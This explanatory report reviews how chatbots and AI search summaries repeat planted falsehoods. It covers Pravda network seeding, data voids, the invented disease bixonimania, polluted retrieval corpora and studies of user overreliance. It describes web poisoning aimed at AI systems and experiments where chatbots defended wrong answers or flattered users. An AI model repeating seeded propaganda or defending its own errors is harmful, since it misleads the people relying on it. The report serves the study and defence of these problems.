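People who search for a rumour instead of asking a chatbot may find the same planted pages, so the test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026 included search engines as well as chatbots. The researchers took 15 false stories that foreign governments or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot corrected the premise.

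NPR counted an answer as a rebuttal only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots did this in about three-quarters of answers (roughly 135 of 180).

That failure rate of one in four is no better than NewsGuard's own result for July 2025, but ordinary search results left a story completely unchallenged more often, and AI summaries did so more often still. Google's summaries still rebutted most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to rebut most of them and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 summaries.

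AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as search engines listed them, so avoiding propaganda sites does not explain why the chatbots did better. Part of their advantage probably came from how they handled such pages. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Bad sources may still do harm, since Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed than in answers that rebutted the story. All the questions were in English, and results may be worse in other languages.

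### Why chatbots cite the Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper of the same name. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard concluded that the network was trying to influence chatbots instead of persuading people directly. This tactic is known as LLM grooming.

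Sadeghi's evidence includes the network's output of tens of thousands of articles a week, which seems far more than any human audience would need. She also cites the propagandist Dougan, who told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a different network, and his remark shows what he hoped for without establishing that the method works.

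Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed that chatbots cite Pravda because nobody else has written about the subject. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard's report, five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, collecting 416 answers.

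Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited Pravda. NewsGuard's questions accounted for 14 of the citations, the obscure stories for 20, and the well-known falsehoods for none. Most answers that cited Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or came from disinformation outlets, and only four used Pravda to support the claim. But about ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes a propaganda site look like an ordinary news source.

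These results are much less alarming than NewsGuard's, partly because the two groups asked different questions. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones meant to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. Some companies may also have improved their systems between the two tests. But 416 answers to 13 questions are a small sample to generalise from, as the researchers acknowledge, and nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

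The two explanations are compatible, because seeding explains why a false page exists and a data void explains why a system uses it. In January 2025, for example, Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainians. Denmark's military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. Reliable outlets have no reason to write about a pilot who doesn't exist until the rumour spreads, so a fabricated event creates its own data void, as the hot-dog championship did.

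Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. This is a reason to doubt that Pravda chooses its subjects with chatbots in mind, but a network that publishes so much will fill many voids whether or not it aims at them.

The explanations do conflict over training. If Pravda's articles had changed what models learned, chatbots should also have repeated its claims on well-known subjects, where good pages are easy to find, but Alyukov's group found no sign of this. Propaganda can probably influence training under other conditions. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, apparently because the state controls so much of what people publish in Chinese. A few hundred English websites are much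 less likely to have that effect, because far more independent reporting is available in English.

The pattern across languages also fits the data-void explanation. Sadeghi reports that tests by The Times and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda in languages such as Gaelic, Finnish and Danish, which have fewer reliable pages. In 2026 Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR's account of their working paper. A lack of good pages is therefore the better-supported explanation for most Pravda citations, though Russian publishers benefit from that lack and sometimes cause it.

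### Which defences researchers have measured

Blocking known propaganda sites does not seem to be enough. By May 2025, NewsGuard had found that some chatbots no longer cited Pravda but still repeated the same claims, citing other unreliable sites instead. New domains appear constantly, and most of the claims start elsewhere.

The evidence for publishing better pages is stronger. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false stories once the articles are in the training text. Full Fact's trial gives weaker evidence that such articles also help when chatbots find them through search, since some chatbots corrected their answers after the charity published a check. Both remedies take time, and a rumour can do its damage in the first few days.

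A company can also choose sources more carefully. In NPR's October test, ChatGPT promoted the fake local news sites, but Google's products, which had access to the same web, did not. Because the test compared whole products, it doesn't show which safeguard made the difference, but it does show that a system can avoid such sites without giving up web search.

When chatbots decline more questions, as they did in August 2024, they make fewer false claims but also give fewer useful rebuttals. Microsoft has since stopped showing AI summaries for the questions NPR sent it that had produced bad answers. Users now see only the ordinary search results for those questions, but this approach works only for questions somebody has reported.

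Alyukov and colleagues suggest warning people when a question falls into a data void. Google already displays warning banners above some search results, but inconsistently, and researchers know little about their use in chatbots. Readers could use NewsGuard's ratings to learn who is behind a site, though NewsGuard's September audit did not test whether people who saw the ratings were misled less often.

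One defence for users is to tell a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, does this and says the second answer is usually better, but he bases this on his experience rather than an experiment.

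## What users do with the answers

Few people will ask a chatbot to look at the evidence again unless something makes them doubt its first answer. Researchers have asked people how much they trust AI answers, recorded which links they open, and given them false answers to see who notices.

### How labels and links affect trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed 4,927 people, a representative sample of American adults, answers to nine search questions, including whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. All the text came from Google's AI Overviews, but some participants saw it labelled as AI-generated and others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the text was, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend.

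On average, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had produced it. This result is fragile because its statistical significance changed in one of the researchers' own checks. Of the nine questions, only the one about inflation produced a clear drop in trust.

Adding links raised both trust and willingness to share. Broken or invented links raised trust as much as links to valid sources. Participants could have checked the links by clicking, and those who saw links did click more and spend longer on the answers, but too few seem to have noticed the bad ones to change the average. The effect was strongest among people without a college degree, and it was statistically significant for three of the nine questions.

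Li and Aral also tried colouring the text by how confident the AI was. One version marked uncertain passages in orange, and another also marked confident passages in green. Both lowered trust, but the orange-only version lowered it more. They conclude that this highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. But no version used green alone, so the orange passages could account for the whole drop.

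Participants trusted an answer more if it came with a note that 65% to 95% of users had found it helpful than if the figure was 5% to 35%, although the researchers had picked the numbers at random. Google's own explanation of how its AI search works made no difference to their trust on average.

All of these are ratings of a text. Nobody had to decide whether a particular claim was true, or do anything because of it.

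### How often people open a source

Bender's claim that summaries discourage people from opening links is easier to test, because browsers can record clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center track them in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an overview (26% compared with 16%).

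The searches that produce overviews may need fewer clicks even without one. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they could not rule out other causes. They identified which searches produced overviews by repeating them in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March. They counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, which makes the 1% figure slightly too low if people opened others.

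*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment on causation. Participants in the United States used a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks per search to other websites, not counting advertisements. People for whom the extension hid the overview made 0.61. The overviews thus cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved much the same, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page.

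In a later account, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and say that links inside overviews produced about 8% of clicks. If that 8% is a share of clicks from pages with an overview, people opened roughly three cited links per 100 overviews, which is more than in Pew's data but still very few.

Both groups were equally satisfied with Google and gave almost identical ratings for the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. More than 95% either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. So the overviews don't seem to have made searching feel better. But the survey did not measure whether people found correct answers, and someone who believes a false overview may be just as satisfied as someone who reads a true one.

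A further 295 participants had all their searches redirected to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many dropped out or installed other software to get around the redirect. Those who stayed clicked even less and were less satisfied, but they may not resemble the people who left.

These participants were paid volunteers using Chrome on a computer, so the results may not hold for phones. But they were searching for their own reasons, which is rare in this research.

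Clicks on sources are an imperfect sign that users are checking an answer. Someone looking up a film's length has little reason to open a source, and someone who opens one may only want to read more. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted the AI text more clicked more often but spent less time on that text.

### When the answer is wrong

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer that one could have checked or doubted. To measure it, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, so they usually plant errors in them.

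In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people nine questions each about online videos, such as which gallery thieves broke into during the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some people had only the videos, while others also had an AI assistant that could process them. For one group, the assistant was helpful for the first six questions and then gave plausible false answers to the last three.

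When people in that group skipped the relevant part of the video, they got only about 20% of the last three questions right. With the longer videos (one to five minutes), up to 51.3% of participants accepted the false answer without checking it against the video. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was right, wrong or absent. Some people did become suspicious. With short videos, the share of answers that people checked against the video after asking the assistant rose from 7.9% to 15.7% when the assistant began giving false answers.

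Accepting a seventh answer after six good ones was not obviously unreasonable. The experiment therefore shows how people can be misled when they defer to a previously reliable system that suddenly gives a wrong answer. It doesn't show how often people would accept errors from a system that had already made some.

*Can You Tell Me?* reports a similar effect in search. People answering yes-or-no questions about medical treatments got fewer right when the AI Overview on the page contained a wrong answer.

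*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of 77 people, recruited from two universities, who worked with a chatbot instructed to make errors. The researchers recorded participants' clicks and keystrokes as they ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's errors in the travel task included wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city.

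Participants who kept more of the errors in their travel plans often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Participants who kept fewer errors pasted less and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the summary task, careful participants tended to read the instructions closely before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, some of the most reliant participants hesitated and questioned the chatbot, which the researchers had told to defend its errors, but still adopted its ranking.

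The researchers set time limits tight enough that participants needed the chatbot, and told them to use it, which encouraged reliance. The behaviour patterns are also only correlations, so making someone paste less often would not necessarily make them notice more errors.

Paid participants may be less careful than a parent asking about honey, because a wrong answer has little consequence for them and working quickly earns them more per hour. But being asked to judge or answer factual questions also makes them think about accuracy, which someone glancing at a phone may not do. These biases work in opposite directions, and the percentages can't be applied to everyday searches.

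### Who checks

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was wrong half the time. People could easily check its answers with a button that opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, so for most of them checking was a habit they either had or didn't have. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no measurable difference to whether they checked it. They were more likely to open ordinary websites if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and less likely if they generally trusted chatbots. The rule for when checking is worthwhile, however, assumes that people can tell which answers to check.

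Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate either. But the researchers wrote most of the questions to produce confusing search results. Checking would probably help more with a question about infant feeding, which health authorities answer clearly.

General trust in chatbots helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the trust people report is related to what they do. But the average level of trust in a survey doesn't show whether people trust the right answers.

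### Why average accuracy can be similar

People who use AI answers are not necessarily worse informed on average. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment with 24 tasks in which people did equally well with Bing Chat and ordinary Bing search, although they felt more successful with the chatbot. In another experiment, people using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google but performed no worse. Møller and colleagues cite studies in the United States and Britain in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as Google did.

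Other results are less favourable. In the *Althea* experiment, people who had used a chatbot judged far fewer claims correctly than people who searched for themselves. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study of medical questions in which people with access to AI checked less and did worse than people without it.

Equal averages can also hide gains on some questions and losses on others. The results for long videos in the experiment by Møller's group show how:

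| | Right answers after watching the relevant part | Right answers after skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Assistant giving false answers | 81% | About 20% |

Suppose an assistant is wrong on 9% of questions, as AI Overviews were in Oumi's later test. People who skip the video and rely on the assistant would get 0.91 × 85% + 0.09 × 20%, or about 79%, right. That is much better than the 50% they would get with neither, but worse than the 86% they would get by watching the video. If about four in five of them would otherwise have watched it, the assistant would leave their average score unchanged.

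This calculation assumes that watchers and skippers are equally able, although the watchers may have been more careful to begin with. Still, it suggests why comparisons of averages so often show no clear difference. An AI answer helps people who would not have looked at the evidence anyway, but leaves those who stop looking because of it worse off.

### Passages, full texts and AI explanations

A useful aid makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject many right ones. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three aids on 162 people, who each judged 15 AI answers about articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

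People accepted 71.5% of answers with the full article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the AI explanation. Overall accuracy was similar, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%. With $a$ for the share of answers accepted, $c$ for the share judged correctly, and 30% of answers wrong, simple algebra gives the rates for right and wrong answers separately:

$$\text{right answers accepted} = \frac{a + c - 0.3}{1.4} \qquad \text{wrong answers accepted} = \frac{a - c + 0.3}{0.6}$$

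The results are approximate, because the 30% is itself an average:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

With the AI explanation, people accepted about six in ten wrong answers. With the paragraphs, they caught twice as many errors but also rejected more right answers. With the full article, they better balanced catching errors against accepting right answers, but took the longest. The article's advantage over the AI explanation was clearest for answers that combined information from several parts of it.

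Which aid is best depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If people treated a more accurate system the same way, and it made 90 errors in 1,000 answers, they would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject about 144 right ones when given the paragraphs. With the AI explanation, they would accept 54 wrong answers and reject 18 right ones. They would make fewer mistakes in total with the explanation, but a parent asking about medicines would probably still prefer the paragraphs.

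The test was somewhat unfair to AI explanations. The researchers told the model to justify each of its own answers, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. A model told to look for problems might do better, but the result is still a warning about any system that defends its own answers.

Participants rated the three aids about equally trustworthy. However, those who read AI explanations trusted the answers themselves more, and people who trusted the answers more accepted more of them.

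*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also supports showing people evidence rather than the AI's verdict. It reports tests of several aids for people checking facts, in cases where the AI was not very confident. Seeing search results and a list of evidence, without the AI's verdict, made people more accurate when the verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. No other aid did both. Irons and colleagues found that showing passages led people to reject some right answers, but this study did not, so the evidence for showing passages is good but not consistent.

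Links may help even when people don't open them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) discusses an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, even though they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. But the researchers had chosen sources with correct information. Real citations often don't support the answer, and Li and Aral's participants trusted answers with bad links as much as answers with good ones. A passage beside the answer also helps because people can read it without clicking.

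### Warnings, tone and asking again

A general warning about AI may make people more alert to certain errors. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people videos under five minutes long that described language models as machines, tools or companions. In a second study, with 604 participants, those who saw the "machines" video were less likely to rely on answers that were logically inconsistent. Answers that are consistent but false, such as a clear and confident statement that honey is safe for babies from six months, remain a harder problem.

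Warnings attached to particular answers can work too. Irons and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered trust in AI and raised users' accuracy. Li and Aral found that orange highlighting also lowered trust, but they didn't measure whether it helped people tell true statements from false ones. Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people give their own answer before they see the system's. Liu and Zhou's group says this takes more effort and may lead people to reject good advice.

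There is less evidence for giving chatbots a colder tone. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half the participants had a warm chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", and the other half had a neutral one. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Warmth also seemed to raise agreement with right answers by a similar amount, though that result just missed statistical significance, and it had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. A colder chatbot might therefore make people more sceptical of everything it tells them.

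No experiment seems to have tested Caulfield's advice to ask the chatbot to look at the evidence again. The nearest evidence is that participants in the same experiment who sent the chatbot more messages got more questions right overall. The link was no longer significant for questions the chatbot first answered wrong. The researchers did not assign people to ask follow-up questions, so more diligent participants may have sent more messages. A follow-up question can also backfire if the chatbot defends its mistake, as the one in the laboratory study did.

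Knowing more about the technology may help. Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI and chatbots got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do significantly worse when it was right. But they were not significantly less likely to agree with its wrong answers, so it isn't clear that they were better at rejecting them. The study didn't test whether teaching people about chatbots would have the same effect.

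## How errors spread from answers back to the web

A parent who believes a wrong answer about honey may pass it on to other parents in an online forum. If a search engine indexes the thread, a chatbot can find it when someone else asks, and cite it as evidence. Researchers and journalists have documented each step (publication, indexing and retrieval), but they have rarely followed one error through all three.

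### The older problem on Wikipedia

In 2008 a student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. The Independent, The Daily Telegraph and other newspapers repeated it, and so did books from two university presses. Anyone who questioned the nickname could then find respectable sources for it, but those sources had no evidence beyond Wikipedia.

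Somebody adds a claim to Wikipedia without a source, a writer copies it without mentioning Wikipedia, and an editor then cites the writer as the source. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this pattern "citogenesis" in 2011. The error is harder to remove if the writer is reputable. In 2009, for example, someone wrote on Wikipedia that a Casio watch came out in 1991, and the BBC repeated this two years later. The right year was 1989, but editors couldn't restore it until another news outlet wrote about the mistake in 2019.

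Wikipedia keeps a public edit history, so a sceptical reader can check whether a source is older than the claim it supports. But most chatbot conversations are private, so when a blogger copies an answer without mentioning the chatbot, readers can't tell where the claim came from.

### Documented cases involving AI

The advice to put glue on pizza came closest to spreading from an AI answer to the web and back into an AI answer, because it reappeared with a news article about the original mistake as its source.

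Other cases show only some of the steps by which errors spread. Memon and West report that by January 2024 Google's search engine was indexing text by an AI chatbot on the question-and-answer site Quora, and that Google Scholar had indexed papers written entirely by ChatGPT. They also asked two AI search engines about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Both explained the theory and supplied false citations. If someone had posted either explanation online, it might have been the only page on the subject.

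The best-known case is bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it as a test. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers not yet reviewed by other scientists) in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The preprints included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

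Not every user would have come across bixonimania. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, then suggested bixonimania after ruling these out.

Other researchers then cited the invented disease in a study of dark skin around the eyes, published in the journal Cureus. The journal retracted the study on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and says the study's authors disagree with the decision.

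The planted pages led to both chatbots' answers and a journal article, but it is less clear whether the two are connected. The researchers who wrote the article may have got the reference from a chatbot, since anyone who had read the preprint would probably not have cited it, but nobody has shown this. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article then made chatbots treat the disease as more real, because a reviewed journal now mentioned it. She gives no measurements, and either effect would be hard to separate from the influence of the original preprints.

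The Cureus article cited a real preprint about a fake disease. Chatbots also invent references to papers that don't exist, and authors sometimes include these references in published work. Later authors can copy such a reference without looking for the paper it cites, and each copy makes it look better established. Osmanovic Thunström mentions reports that fake references in academic papers are increasing exponentially, but she gives no count and no example of a chatbot later using one as evidence.

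Through Grokipedia, one company's AI can supply evidence to another's without a person repeating it. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025). In tests by The Guardian, ChatGPT running on GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia on subjects such as the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content has also appeared in Claude's answers. A citation to Grokipedia doesn't by itself show that an answer was false.

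*What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia, which launched in October 2025 with 885,279 articles, used a smaller share of reliable sources and a larger share of unreliable ones than English Wikipedia. Grokipedia articles that do not carry Wikipedia's free licence were 3.2 times as likely as the corresponding Wikipedia articles to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable.

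For now, Grokipedia is a minor source. The marketing software company Ahrefs counted 24.9 million AI citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia, a ratio of about 70 to one, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026).

### Answering from polluted text

These cases show that the loop can happen, but not how much damage it does. In an early experiment on the last step of the loop, *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one document for each of about 3,000 questions. They added these documents to the text that question-answering systems searched, and counted how many questions the systems still answered correctly. The original text was Wikipedia for about half of the questions and 2020 news about Covid-19 for the rest.

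In one version of the experiment, GPT-3.5 simply wrote a background document for each question, so any false statements were its own mistakes. In the others, it wrote in support of a false answer that the researchers had chosen. The table gives the results for the system that did best on the Wikipedia questions:

| Documents added | Right answers, Wikipedia | Right answers, Covid news |
|---|---|---|
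| None | 49.7% | 23.6% |
| Background documents with GPT-3.5's own mistakes | 47.4% | 20.1% |
| Real articles altered to support a false answer | 42.8% | 19.3% |
| New articles supporting a false answer | 42.3% | 15.7% |
| The false answer restated ten times | 30.5% | 11.7% |

Only the second row resembles the loop, because it shows the effect of an AI's unintentional mistakes. These reduced this system's right answers by about 5% on Wikipedia and 15% on Covid news. Another of the four systems had no drop on Wikipedia but a 39% drop on Covid news. Deliberate falsehoods did more harm, reducing right answers by 14% to 87%.

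The added text made up no more than 0.1% of the whole, but each document was about one of the test questions, so it formed a much larger share of the text on that subject. The same amount of false text on subjects nobody asked about would have had almost no effect. The systems also date from 2023 and were trained to answer from clean text, which left them poorly prepared to reject false passages. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots, but a few pages that closely match a question can still affect their answers, as the made-up hot-dog championship showed in 2026.

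### Whether search engines prefer AI-written pages

An AI-written page does more harm if search engines rank it above pages that people wrote. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested for this bias by having AI models rewrite thousands of passages without changing their meaning, then searching a collection that contained both the rewrites and the originals. Neural retrievers, which compare texts as vectors, tended to rank the AI versions higher. The researchers suggested that AI text is easier for these retrievers to match because it is more focused and predictable.

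Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the preference in four retrievers. But all four had been through the same further training, in which a retriever learns from questions that people have matched with relevant passages. The researchers therefore tested other retrievers before and after this kind of training. These are the results for two of them on 7,830 questions from Google searches:

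| Retriever | Human version of the right passage ranked first | AI version ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, before | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Contriever, after | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| E5, before | 33.2% | 19.7% |
| E5, after | 26.1% | 35.1% |

Both retrievers ranked human text higher at first and AI text higher afterwards. The pattern was less consistent on a second collection, of scientific abstracts, where E5 ranked AI text much higher from the start. Xion and Nejdl also found that predictability did little to explain the rankings. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that the training examples teach retrievers to treat superficial features of a text as signs of relevance, and that AI-written text happens to have those features.

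If training causes the preference, developers can reduce it by changing the training, as Dai's group had already done with some success. Older search methods, which match words, show no consistent preference for either kind of text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

A retriever that prefers AI-written text would favor an accurate AI rewrite of the health service's advice on honey as much as an AI-written blog post that got the age wrong. The model that writes the answer may also make up for the retriever's preference, but only if the search returns at least one true page. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), GPT and LLaMA models tended to rate false passages they had written above true passages written by people. But when GPT had to answer questions from the passages, it strongly preferred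 the true ones.

In simulations that ran the whole loop many times, AI text consistently outranked human text and pushed people's pages out of view. However, these results depend on assumptions about how much AI text people publish, and the real web also includes people who correct mistakes.

### Why republishing can help or harm

Republishing AI answers does not always make the web less accurate. A simple model shows why, though its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. Let $x$ be the share of pages on a topic that are false, and suppose that a system's answers on that topic are wrong at this rate:

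$$w = 0.02 + 0.8x$$

The 0.02 stands for mistakes the system makes even when every page is right. The $0.8x$ stands for mistakes it takes from false pages, and it is smaller than $x$ because the system rejects some of them. If people republish the answers, and these new pages replace a fraction $r$ of the old ones in each round, the share of false pages becomes:

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-r)\,x + r\,(0.02 + 0.8x) = x + 0.2r\,(0.10 - x)$$

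The last term is positive when $x$ is below 10% and negative when it is above. Republishing therefore moves the share towards 10% from either side. If 2% of the pages are false, 3.6% of the answers are wrong, so the new pages are worse than the old ones. If 30% of the pages are false, 26% of the answers are wrong, so the new pages are slightly better. With a quarter of the pages replaced in each round, the results are:

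| False pages at the start | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 22% | 11.5% |

In this model, republished answers can degrade web information more on a subject that health authorities cover well, such as infant feeding, than on a subject full of rumours.

The model assumes that people publish right and wrong answers equally often, that nobody adds pages from their own knowledge or corrects existing ones, that the system treats new and old pages alike, and that its two error rates never change. Some of these assumptions strongly affect the result. If the system repeated 95% of the errors on false pages instead of 80%, the share of false pages would settle at 40%.

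What people choose to publish matters even more. Wrong answers may be more surprising than right ones, and so more tempting to publish. If each wrong answer were twice as likely as a right one to appear on a new page, the share would settle at about 79%. If people checked answers first, and each wrong one were only half as likely as a right one to appear, it would settle at 1.7%. Nobody seems to have measured which is closer to what people do.

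### Training on AI-written text

Errors can also return when developers train a new model on text from the web. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of language models, each trained on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models wrote repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

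Chance explains much of the loss of rare facts when models train on earlier models' output. Suppose a model writes the 1,000 documents its successor learns from, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning a particular fact. The chance that none of them mentions it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If none does, no later model in the series can learn the fact.

Critics replied that developers keep the old web text when they collect new text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each model's output to the original human text instead of replacing that text, and the models did not collapse. In this more realistic set-up, the original documents in the example would still contain the rare fact. Google's AI Overviews also became more accurate in Oumi's tests after Google moved to a newer model.

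Keeping human text in the training data preserves rare facts, but it also preserves false claims. Training a model on everything people have published includes the preprints about bixonimania, unless someone filters them out. Web-grounded systems can repeat a false page long before any model trains on it.

### The same mistake for everyone

People made mistakes before they had chatbots, but their mistakes differed from person to person. Suppose a million people look up the same 100 facts and are wrong 9% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, about 90,000 people are wrong about each fact, so someone who is wrong will soon meet someone who knows better. If they all get the same answers from one system, everyone is wrong about the same nine facts. Both cases produce 9 million false beliefs, but in the second, nobody in the group knows the right answers to those nine. A parent who doubts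 the advice on honey may ask a grandparent who has used the same chatbot.

Shared mistakes also make the loop harder to break. If three bloggers each make independent mistakes 9% of the time, all three will be wrong about the same fact less than once in 1,000. If they all copy the same answer from a source with that error rate, all three will be wrong 9% of the time. A system that compares their pages will find three sources that agree on the mistake, as newspapers did about the Brazilian aardvark.

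Real chatbots are less uniform than this, and Full Fact found that some contradicted their own earlier answers. Having one supplier of answers also makes errors easier to correct, since Google can fix an overview for everyone at once, while nobody can correct a rumour in thousands of private conversations. But the correction doesn't reach pages where people have already repeated the mistake.

### Fewer visits to the sites that supply the answers

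AI answers depend on people who publish correct information, and many of those people depend on visitors. Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed that AI Overviews take some of those visitors away. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, cited by Xu and colleagues, estimate that the overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. That estimate did not come from a randomised experiment, so other differences between the articles compared could account for some of the estimated drop.

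The evidence about other publishers is weaker. Xu's group also cites a survey in which large publishers reported a median year-on-year fall of 10% in visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall AI caused. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell by 90%. These are extreme cases, but at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited carried display advertising, so their owners normally earn something from a visit.

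Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe where this could lead. Newspapers would lose subscribers and advertising, Wikipedia would find it harder to attract donations, and other site owners would no longer know whether anybody read their work. Some would publish less or stop. AI systems would then have less good text to draw on, and the web and the systems could decline together.

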